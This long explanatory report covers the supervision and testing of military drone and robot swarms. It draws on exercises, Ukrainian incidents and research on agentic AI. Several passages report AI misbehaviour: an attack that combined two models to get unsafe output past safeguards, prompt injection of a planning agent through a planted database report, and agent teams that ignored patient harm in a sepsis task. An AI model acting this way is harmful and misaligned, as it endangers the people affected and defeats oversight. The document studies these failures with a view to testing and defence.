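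*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game for studying this, based on escape rooms. The player sends simulated robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. When assigning a task, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone, and a timer counts down from that estimate. The player cannot watch all the robots continuously and has to rely on the timers. The game measures fan-out by recording how many robots are active each second. A later version added walls, traffic and robots that could plan their own routes and carry out a list of tasks.

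When Perkins and colleagues tested the new model, it predicted the measured fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same result from a second study in less predictable surroundings.

The robots in the first game were so simple that the researchers could calculate their working time from distance and speed. Nobody can do that for a vehicle that may encounter a mine or lose its satellite signal, so a commander cannot simply put real values into the model. The model still suggests that training officers to understand a vehicle's limits accurately could raise fan-out without changing the vehicle. A software update could temporarily lower fan-out if it changes the vehicle's abilities and officers don't adjust their expectations.

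### One commander and a hundred robots

The estimates so far assume that a person deals with vehicles one at a time. In the OFFSET exercises, discussed in the previous section, one person gave orders to groups of vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard this was during the final exercise in November 2021 and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

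The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles in a three-dimensional model of the mock town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that the commander could start in stages. After that, the commander mostly gave orders such as "survey this building". Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and these planned their own routes and went home when their batteries ran low. On one shift, the opening plan contained eight such tasks for a fleet of 91 vehicles. The ordinary fan-out formula does not apply here because the commander paid more attention to the tasks than to the vehicles.

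Two people took turns as commander. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and a meter recorded the noise around them. An algorithm used these data to estimate their workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours. Of these, 377 showed overload, which amounts to about half an hour. Adams and colleagues give this share as 3.2 percent, although 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1 percent.

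That half hour was not spread evenly. Four kinds of situation stand out:

- **Launching everything at once.** On the day that important visitors came, the team wanted all 91 vehicles in the air or on the road immediately. While most of the visitors were watching, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the shift. The commander usually let blocked vehicles sort themselves out, but this time stepped in early to keep the swarm moving.
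- **Working out what had happened to the vehicles.** The highest estimate of that shift came when the commander was trying to tell which drones were stuck, which had finished and which the mock enemy had put out of action. The same kind of stocktaking later caused an overload of 3 minutes and 35 seconds.
- **Failing communications.** The longest overload of all, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The team was using only 30 simulated vehicles at the time. Later in the same shift, the commander directed more than 100 simulated vehicles with a workload that was mostly normal.
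- **Choosing vehicles by hand.** One commander felt "red lined" when he or she could not rely on the software to pick vehicles. In one case it might have launched real drones instead of simulated ones while safety staff were standing nearby.

The number of vehicles therefore explains only part of the workload. Thirty vehicles with a broken network were harder to command than a hundred following a plan. In battle, an enemy will try to cause this kind of breakdown.

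The figure of 100 robots calls for caution. On the visitors' day the commander used 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but not all at once, and the fleet included 30 simulated vehicles. When the fleet of real vehicles was largest, at 140, both commanders were working at the same time. The commander whose workload the team measured was never overloaded and said that sharing the work made it easier. The other found it harder because the two had to talk more and work out whose order had caused what.

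Both commanders had also helped develop the system, had worked on the project for four years, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably do worse. The ratio of one to a hundred also excludes the people who swapped batteries, watched for accidents, ran the software that passed on orders, and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones.

Finding targets was also unusually easy. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and a drone could identify any tag it saw almost automatically. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that makes more mistakes, or reports how confident it is, could increase the workload. The hostile tags could disable a vehicle, but no thinking opponent tried to deceive the swarm or exploit the commander's busiest moments.

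The workload measure also has weaknesses. The headset could not track eye movements, so the team filled in the visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single drone. The noise meter broke on every shift. Stress raises the heart rate, so it probably made some estimates too high. More importantly, the algorithm estimated how hard the commanders were working, and a person who has not noticed a problem may feel comfortable. In the four-aircraft experiment, unnoticed problems caused most of the delay.

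### Supervising groups instead of vehicles

The battalion might use the OFFSET method to close the gap between 18 vehicles and 40. Suppose it divides the vehicles into five groups of eight, as in the previous section, and each group needs four minutes of attention after every eight minutes alone. Each group then takes up a third of an officer's time. Two groups take up 67 percent, just under the 70 percent at which performance starts to suffer. Three officers could therefore handle six groups, one more than the battalion has.

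Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), found that directing robots in groups is necessary for very large teams but makes it harder to observe and direct any single robot. This reduced oversight and control may be acceptable for six supply vehicles on the same road, but much less so for loitering munitions near a village.

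The arrangement also fails if the officer has to attend to individual vehicles too often. If two of a group's eight vehicles each need an extra two minutes of attention in every cycle, the group takes eight minutes of the officer's time instead of four, and one officer can handle only two groups, with no time to spare.

### Ratios reported from Ukraine and China

Perkins, Sevil and Johnson wrote in 2025 that, in practice, it still takes at least one person to operate one robot. They cite a 2005 study of rescue robots, but the CSIS count of three to six people per strike drone in Ukraine is consistent with their claim. Reports from 2026 describe an attempt to reduce the number of people needed per supply drone.

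The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that lets one operator control several drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans a route for each drone to avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only for the last few minutes of each flight.

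Those last minutes probably limit how many drones one person can manage. In an invented example, each drone flies alone for 17 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control, so fan-out is 17/3 + 1, or about six. Launching the drones one at a time, so that they arrive three minutes apart, lets the operator give each one full attention. If all six arrive together, the rest have to circle while the operator controls one, using up their batteries within range of the enemy.

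According to the ministry, the system helped the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not give the number of drones per operator or separate the effect of group control from other possible causes, such as having more drones or losing fewer to jamming. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) quotes a regional recruitment office as saying that the system reduces the load on operators, but offers no measurement.

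Delivering supplies also suits this method better than most military tasks. The destination is known in advance, all the drones do the same thing, and a mistake usually means losing a load of supplies. A strike drone needs the most human judgement in its final minutes, and a reconnaissance drone may need it at any time.

Chinese state media have reported a much higher figure, describing a system called Atlas that can control up to 96 drones. Calculating a ratio of drones to people also requires knowing how many people share the work. Drones flying a rehearsed pattern may need almost no supervision, but the same number searching for targets under jamming could need a great deal. Without the neglect, interaction and wait times for a realistic task, the figure is better evidence of how many drones the system can launch and communicate with than of how many one person can supervise.

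The British Army has been testing on a smaller scale. Dstl, the UK government's defence research laboratory, reports eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft in realistic conditions. A trial with eight aircraft and careful records of when people had to step in would be more useful for estimating a workable ratio of aircraft to supervisors than a demonstration with 96 aircraft and no such records.

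### When the number of vehicles changes

All these ratios are based on a fixed number of vehicles. In a battle, that number changes as machines crash, run out of power or arrive from another unit, and an officer may suddenly have to take over a colleague's share.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people react to changes in swarm size. They showed 34 online participants a series of seven-second clips in which four to 24 simulated drones moved across a map. One drone vanished during each clip. Participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

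How hard people found it to handle a given number of drones depended partly on the previous clip. After the number rose by two or four, they tended to find the task as easy as when the number had stayed the same, or easier. After it fell by two, they tended to find the task as hard or harder, as if some of the earlier strain remained. Neither change had much effect on how often they got the colour right.

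With larger changes, of eight drones or more, the differences in reported workload shrank or disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Several participants described large increases as stressful or said they felt panicked.

The task was very different from command. Participants gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could easily report a missing drone by itself. The effects were also modest, and strain after a seven-second clip may not resemble strain after an hour of fighting. Still, the results give some reason to hand over vehicles a few at a time when circumstances allow.

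In the battalion, three officers share five groups of eight vehicles. Two officers have two groups each and the third has one. If an officer with two groups is wounded, the other two have to cover all five. One of them goes from 16 vehicles to 24 within a minute or so and has no spare time. A plan that needs all three officers at their posts until dawn has too many vehicles, even if the ratio looked acceptable at the start.

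## Predicting what several autonomous functions will do together and against an enemy

An officer can count on a vehicle to work alone for ten minutes only if it behaves in battle much as it did in testing. Testers usually test each function by itself first, and some of what they learn carries over to the whole force. Suppose each of the battalion's eight functions works in 99 percent of its trials. If their failures are unrelated, all eight will work at once about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸).

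That calculation covers functions that fail, but not functions that each work as designed and still produce a bad result together. Ukraine lost an expensive weapon this way in January 2026, according to *Пилоты сбивают дипстрайки* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Focus. A Ukrainian crew launched a Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, at an important target and gave proper notice of the flight. A widely used monitoring system marked it as hostile anyway. Ukrainian jammers cut its link to the crew, so it flew back to its fallback point and circled there without a signal. Interceptor crews saw a drone that was marked as hostile and behaving like an enemy drone, mistook it for a similar-looking Russian V2U, and shot it down.

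Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who reconstructed the incident, did not blame the pilots. The jammers worked, the munition followed its lost-link routine, and the interceptors hit what they aimed at. The only error was the label, which each later step made more believable. Beskrestnov expects more such losses as Ukraine fields more interceptors.

### What testers have to assume

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much such tests can establish about agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools, memory and sometimes other AI systems. For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, they collected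 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and found that the practices rely on eight assumptions, all of which agentic AI weakens.

| What testers assume | Why it may not hold for agentic AI |
|---|---|
| A few sample cases can stand for the rest | The AI can combine its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The AI chooses which sources to consult |
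| The system's connections stay the same | It may gain new tools, data feeds and helper agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are comparable | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory can alter its behaviour without a software update |
| The goal stays fixed | The AI can reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
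| Parts behave the same way once connected | Agents send one another text that no tester has seen |
| A person can supervise the system | It may be too opaque, fast or changeable to follow |

In one scenario, software proposes to move a maintenance unit to another area. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would class both as "unit reassignments" and might check only one. If the tester checks only the maintenance unit's move, they won't learn from the test that the software can leave an attack unprotected.

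Memory causes a less visible problem. In another scenario, an officer coming on watch takes over a picture of the surrounding sea from AI software. The software has stored its own guesses alongside real observations without marking which is which, and its behaviour now depends partly on those guesses. Since nobody has changed the software, no rule requires a new test.

Richard and colleagues reasoned from public documents and a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They did not test a military system, and they left out simple rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning. In the battalion, their findings apply most directly to the planning function. A jammer that picks its response from a fixed list satisfies most of the eight assumptions. But if the planning software decides where and when the jammer goes, the jammer's effect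 on the battle also becomes hard to predict.

### Four ways a combination can go wrong

Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which connected agents cause trouble that tests of single agents miss.

Autonomous functions can produce valid outputs that conflict. In one scenario, a planning system assigns supply, strike and reconnaissance to three separate agents and then merges their plans. Each plan is sound, but the three may assume different timings and different positions for the force. In the battalion, the supply plan might send ammunition over the bridge at 2:00, while the strike plan keeps the bridge road clear from 1:45 to 2:15. The reconnaissance plan might have moved the only aircraft watching that road at 1:30. Checking each plan separately would not reveal these conflicts, because they arise only when the plans are combined.

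In an ordinary headquarters, the supply and strike officers would probably find the clash when they compared their plans. Richard and colleagues point out that this check disappears when software merges the plans. A headquarters could restore part of it by requiring every plan to list the times, places and units it depends on, so that a person or a simple program can compare the lists.

Errors can also seem more certain as agents pass them on. For example, the reconnaissance function might report a shape that is "probably a vehicle". If the planning software shortens this to "vehicle" in its summary, the strike function would receive a target with no sign of doubt. Whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

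The connections also matter in other ways. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of software for coordinating agents affected performance about as much as the choice of AI model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tests this choice by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents work separately, report to a coordinator, talk directly to one another, or both report to a coordinator and talk to one another. If an update lets the battalion's reconnaissance aircraft send targets straight to the munitions, the old test results apply to a different system, even though no single function has changed.

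Finally, autonomous functions working together can produce emergent behaviour, which nobody can trace to one component. This can be useful, and flexible problem-solving is a main reason for using several agents. But emergent behaviour can also get around safeguards that work on each agent alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone.

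### Safety as nobody's job

Civilian experiments show that a team of well-behaved agents can neglect something that each would have handled alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. Each team used a single model.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

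With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and only one and five points with the two weakest.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found less of the harm. When they did find harm, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as outside their task. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested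 the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what safety required of the whole system, and to make one agent responsible for that system, with the power to change anyone's work.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its record on one task therefore predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on the news task.

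The experiments used software and consulting tasks with no enemy, and all the models came from one company, Anthropic. The deliberate clash between goals may also have made the gaps larger than usual. Still, the battalion divides its work in a similar way. Separate functions handle navigation, jamming and resupply, but none of the eight is responsible for leaving the village unharmed. The experiments suggest giving that job to a person or system with the authority to overrule the other functions.

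### What pairwise testing catches and misses

The most direct way to find bad combinations would be to try them all. Suppose each of the battalion's eight functions has six modes. The jamming function, for instance, might be off, listening, or transmitting on one of four bands. The force as a whole then has

*6⁸ = 1,679,616 joint states*

At ten minutes a trial, a team working day and night would need about 32 years to go through them.

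Testers can look at two functions at a time instead. The eight functions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of modes:

*28 × 36 = 1,008 pairwise combinations*

A standard mathematical design covers all 1,008 pairwise combinations of modes in 49 trials, which take a little over eight hours. Each trial puts all eight functions into some mode and so checks 28 of these combinations at once. Any plan needs at least 36 trials, because any two functions have 36 combinations between them, and eight functions need more than 36.

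Examining pairs of functions instead of every joint state saves more work as the force adds functions. A ninth function with six modes would raise the number of joint states to more than ten million, but the number of pairwise combinations to only 1,296.

Pairwise testing should reveal that the jammers block the relay aircraft on a particular band, or that the air-defence function in its fastest mode fires at returning munitions. It works well where most faults depend on only one or two settings. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has established that faults in teams of AI agents follow this pattern.

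Some faults appear only when three functions have particular settings. Suppose the relay aircraft move east only when the jammers use a certain band, and this does harm only when the air-defence function is set to hold fire near friendly aircraft. The eight functions have 12,096 three-way combinations of modes. The 49 trials can include at most 2,744 of them, or 23 percent, so they will probably miss this fault.

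A list of modes also leaves out the number of vehicles, the terrain, what an agentic function has stored from the previous hour, and the order and timing of actions. For example, jamming before moving the relay may have a different result from moving the relay first. An agentic planning function may not have a fixed set of modes, since it can put together new actions as it goes.

Testers also need to repeat each trial, because a dangerous combination may not cause an accident every time. If it causes one only once in 20 trials, a single trial will miss it 95 percent of the time, and a tester needs 59 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing the accident at least once. Running each of the 49 trials 59 times would take 2,891 runs, or about 20 days. That is still a realistic amount of testing, and it would give a commander much better evidence than 49 single runs.

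### The V2U and its attack order

The V2U, the Russian drone that the Ukrainian crews thought they had shot down, shows how one machine's error can spread through a group. Ukraine's military intelligence says the drone can search for and choose targets by itself. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, explains how a group of V2Us divides up its targets. Each drone's wings are a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. Red might take the most important target and orange the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and those behind may follow it.

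Suppose seven drones are to attack seven targets in order, and smoke hides the second drone's wings from the third drone's camera. If the third drone's software treats the second as lost, the third drone moves up and attacks target 2. The fourth then takes target 3, and each drone after it also moves up one target. Five of the seven drones therefore attack the wrong target, leaving two drones on target 2 and none on target 7. This example is only a sketch, as Russia has not published the drone's actual rules.

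Moving up would have been correct if the second drone had crashed, but the third drone's camera shows an empty sky whether its neighbour has crashed or is only hidden. A test with one drone would therefore reveal no fault, and a test with two would show a drone taking over from a missing neighbour, which looks like success. The whole shift appears only in a trial with a longer line and something to block the view.

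Radio messages could remove the ambiguity. The Straits Times describes swarming software from the American company Auterion that lets drones communicate, so that when one is lost another takes over. However, an enemy can jam radio messages, which it cannot do to a visual signal like coloured wings.

Outsiders know the V2U only from its wreckage and its attacks. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that Ukrainian intelligence did not say whether the drones can swarm. The evidence that they can comes from Beskrestnov, who described seven of them forming a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. They then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Observers cannot tell from the attack whether the software mistook civilians for soldiers or its makers told it to attack civilian vehicles,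 which both armies use.

### What an enemy adds

An enemy who discovers a harmful combination of conditions will try to bring it about as often as possible, even if it was rare in ordinary testing. Smoke might drift over a line of V2Us by chance the first time, but a defender who has understood the colour code could produce it on purpose.

Enemies can learn from captured machines. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage. Someone who knows which objects a machine is built to recognize can hide or imitate them. In a test that Hughes describes, a few strips of tape on a stop sign made a driverless car misread it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In another, dabs of paint made software classify a toy-sized turtle as a rifle. Hughes worries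 most about tricks that make harmless things look like targets.

Such tricks do more harm to a force whose machines all use the same software. Suppose four reconnaissance aircraft each miss a disguised truck 10 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. All four will miss it only once in 10,000 attempts. If they share one recognition model and the disguise is designed to fool it, all four may miss the truck every time. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest buying from more than one supplier, although the battalion's officers would then have to learn how several models behave.

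An agentic planning function is vulnerable to another kind of deception, because AI models can follow text they retrieve as if it were instructions. An enemy who puts a false report into a database might change what the software does as well as what it tells its users. Checking the report's format would not catch this.

An enemy can also exploit the links between functions by deceiving one of them. Ukraine mixes decoys with armed drones to wear out Russian air defences, according to London Loves Business' *Ukraine unveils drone swarm tactics as Russia’s air defences come under strain* (2026). If an enemy did this to the battalion, cheap decoys would empty the launchers, and the resupply function would send vehicles towards the crossing, where the enemy could be waiting. The air-defence function might have received a perfect score in its own test for shooting down everything that came near.

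Jamming cuts links that the functions had during their tests. According to an analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief, members of a swarm need to share information such as their own condition, changes at the target and anything that affects their flight. Without that information, each machine does whatever its makers programmed for a lost link. Forty vehicles that coordinate well may then operate separately, using fallback routines that nobody has tested together. The Switchblade looked like an enemy when it returned to its fallback point as designed.

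The enemy also changes its drones, so an air-defence function's success against last year's drones is weak evidence of how it will do against newer ones. Beskrestnov reported in 2025 that Russia had begun training V2Us to dodge interceptor drones. A Ukrainian analyst said in RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) that by May 2026 Russian drones could change their routes during an attack by passing data to one another.

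The interaction between opposing machines is the hardest to test, because the two sides will not hold a joint trial before a war. If the enemy also has eight functions with six modes each, the two forces have about 2.8 trillion joint states, and the battalion cannot list the enemy's modes. Allies can test their machines together. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that soldiers from Britain, the United States and Australia built a system that let their drone swarms share data.

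Knowing one's own software is not enough to predict how a contest with an enemy's software will develop, as an invented example shows. Suppose one side's software sends 1.2 drones to a sector for every enemy drone it detects there, and the other side's sends 0.9. Each full exchange multiplies the numbers by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so they grow by 8 percent a round even though the second side always sends fewer drones than it detects. If the second side had chosen 0.8, the factor would be 0.96 and the numbers would shrink. The outcome depends on the product of the two ratios, and each side knows only its own.

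### Wargames with machines on both sides

Wargames are one way to study such encounters before they happen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes the best-known example, a crisis game in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also adjusted how much freedom their machines had to act in order to show resolve.

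Hughes writes that when a player pulled forces back to calm the situation, the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to exploit. When a player moved forces forward to show determination, without attacking, the machines tended to treat the advance as an imminent threat and opened fire. Players had to consider how both the enemy's machines and their own would interpret a move.

RAND called this work exploratory, and it predates today's language models. It is better evidence that such misreadings are possible than of how often they would occur.

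Another RAND game from the same year was closer to the battalion's situation. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial tabletop game with rules changed so that American and Russian companies could use robotic combat vehicles and jam the other side's. Opponents easily exploited the weaknesses of the remotely controlled vehicles, which did worse than both crewed and fully autonomous ones. Players often used robotic vehicles as bait. They changed their tactics as they discussed what the machines could and could not do, so a test based on the original tactics would soon have been out of date.

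More recent games use AI models as the players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims and avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side extra tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. When the researchers then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

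An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of its simulations. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game may explain such results better than any general tendency of the models. Their own study cannot settle the question because they played each version only a few times. It also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

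One sentence about the goal changed the players' behaviour in the nuclear crisis more than new weapons did. A river crossing is a very different situation, but a planning function tested under the order "hold the far bank by dawn" may also behave differently under "hold the far bank by dawn at any cost". Testers should therefore include the wording of orders among the things they vary.

League and Dawson also warn against trusting repetition too much. Running one model a thousand times precisely measures how that model behaves, including any bias it has, but does not reveal that the bias is there. In their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. A commander who used such a model to play the enemy might prepare for the wrong attack.

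### What can still be predicted

Richard and colleagues found too little support for broad claims such as "the system is safe to use in command and control", but they think testers could support narrower claims as testing methods mature.

A narrow claim states the task, the conditions and the limits within which it holds. Makers of automated cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Battle is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy will try to put the force in conditions the claim doesn't cover. Even so, a commander who knows which conditions the evidence covers can notice when they no longer hold.

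The narrowest claims concern actions that software must block. If a separate program blocks any strike within 500 metres of the village unless an officer approves it, testers can concentrate on that program instead of predicting every plan that might lead to a strike. The rule should hold in all 1,679,616 joint states, provided that the munition's position estimate is accurate. If jamming shifts that estimate by 600 metres, the program could apply the rule correctly and the munition could still hit the village. The test therefore has to include false and missing satellite signals. The next section covers how such limits enter a commander's orders.

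Testers also need to measure how much a system's results vary when nothing has changed. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, two staffs give the same problem to the same planning software and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake. To measure this variation, testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory.

Without that measurement, an apparent improvement may be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared AI agents on retail customer-service tasks in setups meant to be equivalent, and found that scores differed by as much as 18 percentage points. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported gains too small to distinguish from this kind of variation. Some of those gains may still be real, because the study measured the variation with only one model on one set of tasks. But a buyer should ask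 how much scores vary between equivalent setups, as well as how large the gain is.

A commander will fight this battle only once, so the average can hide what matters most to them. Srinivasan and colleagues also looked at the score that only the worst tenth of runs fell below, and the remedies that raised the average generally raised this score too. A battalion could likewise ask by what time the far bank is secure in all but the worst tenth of simulated nights.

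Some evidence will come only from use, which is the reason for staged fielding: starting with few machines and tasks in which errors do little harm, then adding more as results come in. The battalion might first use the planning function to propose supply routes during exercises, then let it move supply vehicles, and only later let it suggest tasks for munitions. Simulation can help choose what to try next, but it can also mislead, as when it predicted a crowd of blocked drones that never formed in the OFFSET exercise.

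For software that learns, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests. Staff can periodically give the frozen and current versions the same inputs and see how much their outputs differ. A difference shows that the system has changed, but someone still has to decide whether it has become better or worse.

All such evidence should have an expiry condition. Some changes are obvious, such as a new model, a new type of vehicle or a new link between functions. Richard and colleagues also want a new review when the make-up of a team of agents changes, even if every member has passed its own tests. Other changes happen without any announcement, as when memory builds up or the enemy repaints its trucks. The battalion could record its claims like this, again with invented values:

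| Claim | Evidence | Expires when |
|---|---|---|
| With four jammers on the listed frequencies, the relay aircraft restore a lost link within 30 seconds at least 95 percent of the time | 59 trials in a row without a failure | Anyone changes the frequencies, the software or the number of jammers |
| No munition strikes within 500 metres of the village without approval | Tests of the blocking program, including with false satellite signals | The navigation software changes, or the enemy uses a new kind of interference |
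| The reconnaissance function identifies enemy trucks at night at least 90 percent of the time | 29 trials in a row without an error, against disguised trucks | The enemy changes its camouflage, or 30 days pass |

The 59 and 29 trials are the smallest numbers of flawless trials that support those percentages with 95 percent confidence, provided the trials are independent. If the software retains information from earlier trials, or if every trial takes place on the same calm night, the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent trials.

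Each claim also needs an owner who watches for the expiry condition and can withdraw the claim. Researchers have not settled how large a change should trigger a new test, so owners must judge this themselves. Too low a threshold would keep machines grounded over harmless changes, while too high a threshold would leave the battalion relying on test results that no longer apply.

A claim may expire in the middle of an attack. If the aircraft report that the enemy's trucks carry a new kind of camouflage net, the evidence for the reconnaissance function's labels no longer applies, and there is no time to collect more. The strike function can carry on, wait for a person to confirm each label, or stop. The commander has to choose one of these before the attack begins and write it into the orders.

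## Deciding what to delegate and giving orders to machines

For each of the eight functions, the commander first has to choose which decisions the order will settle in advance, which the machine will make, and which an officer will make during the attack. The commander can then write down what the strike function should do about a new camouflage net.

### Four ways to direct a function

An officer can steer a machine, approve its actions one at a time, choose a rehearsed play for it, or give it a goal and operating limits. Of these, steering takes the most attention during the attack and produces the fewest surprises, and the opposite is true of giving it a goal and limits.

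| Way of directing | Attention | Communications | What the officer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | All of one person's, for as long as the machine moves | A continuous link, usually with video | Almost every movement, until the link fails |
| Approving each action | One decision per request, whenever a request arrives | A working link at each request | Which actions will happen, but not when requests will come |
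| Choosing a rehearsed play | A choice at the start, and another when the play stops fitting | A short message to start, change or stop it | The general course of events, if conditions resemble the rehearsal |
| Stating a goal with limits | Mostly before the action | One longer message beforehand, then reports of exceptions | The bounds of the behaviour, but not the behaviour itself |

Each remotely steered machine needs its own operator and a link that the enemy can jam. Remote steering still suits short, delicate jobs, such as bringing a supply vehicle the last few metres to a group of wounded soldiers.

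Brief approvals can add up to much of an officer's time, and the enemy can increase the number needed. Suppose each of the battalion's ten munitions asks for permission six times an hour and an officer needs 30 seconds to judge each request. Approvals then take 30 minutes of every hour. If enemy decoys double the number of requests, the officer has no time left for anything else.

A play is a plan that a group of machines has practised together, as in team sports. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) contrast plays with "sequencing", in which a person instructs robots one after another. They asked 23 people to direct three simulated robots towards goals that kept appearing in random places, and predicted the results assuming that people would guide the robots in turn. In the most complicated surroundings, people who had to steer at least two of the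 robots did better than predicted because they switched to spreading the robots out, sending each one only to nearby goals and ignoring distant ones.

The battalion's officers will probably improvise in much the same way when they have too much to do. Preparing the simpler methods beforehand is safer, since nobody has tested an improvised one. Plays also make testing manageable. The eight functions have 1,679,616 joint states, but if the battalion has 12 plays and each fixes the mode of every function, testers can run each play 59 times in 708 trials. At ten minutes a trial, that takes about five days.

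Testers have to evaluate the whole team working together. In another experiment, 11 people led three robots that had to catch three wandering opponents, and each catch required two robots to be close to the same opponent at once. Goodrich and colleagues found that good performance by individual robots did not necessarily produce good team performance.

Giving a machine a goal with limits frees the most attention for the officer, who may then miss a problem. When 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing sums, those who set a series of waypoints were slower to notice that the robot had stopped than those who steered it. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. A machine that works towards a goal therefore has to report when it is stuck, which requires a communications link.

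To choose among the four, the commander can ask how much harm an error could do before anyone corrects it, whether the link is likely to last, and whether the tests cover tonight's conditions. The battalion might give the navigation and resupply functions goals with limits, because most of their errors only cause delays. Jamming and relay share the radio spectrum, so they could follow joint plays. Each attack would still need approval. The planning function could start by needing approval for every change and later move supply vehicles without it.

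### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

A goal with limits is close to what a commander gives a human subordinate under mission command. Hepworth and colleagues collected the principles of mission command from NATO and five Western armies and asked which could apply to machines. They revised a 2020 assessment that R. J. Bunker wrote for the Association of the United States Army.

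| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The change from "partly" to "yes" is based on recent advances in AI and on a fictional story about a robotic vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The story is useful for working out what each principle would mean for a machine, but it can't show that any existing machine meets those principles.

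A machine doesn't trust its commander, but it also doesn't need reassurance before it takes a risk. The difficulty is matching the commander's trust in the machine to its competence. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a small survey of American soldiers who direct air strikes and artillery. They considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Experience may have built their trust, or the soldiers who liked drones may have used them more.

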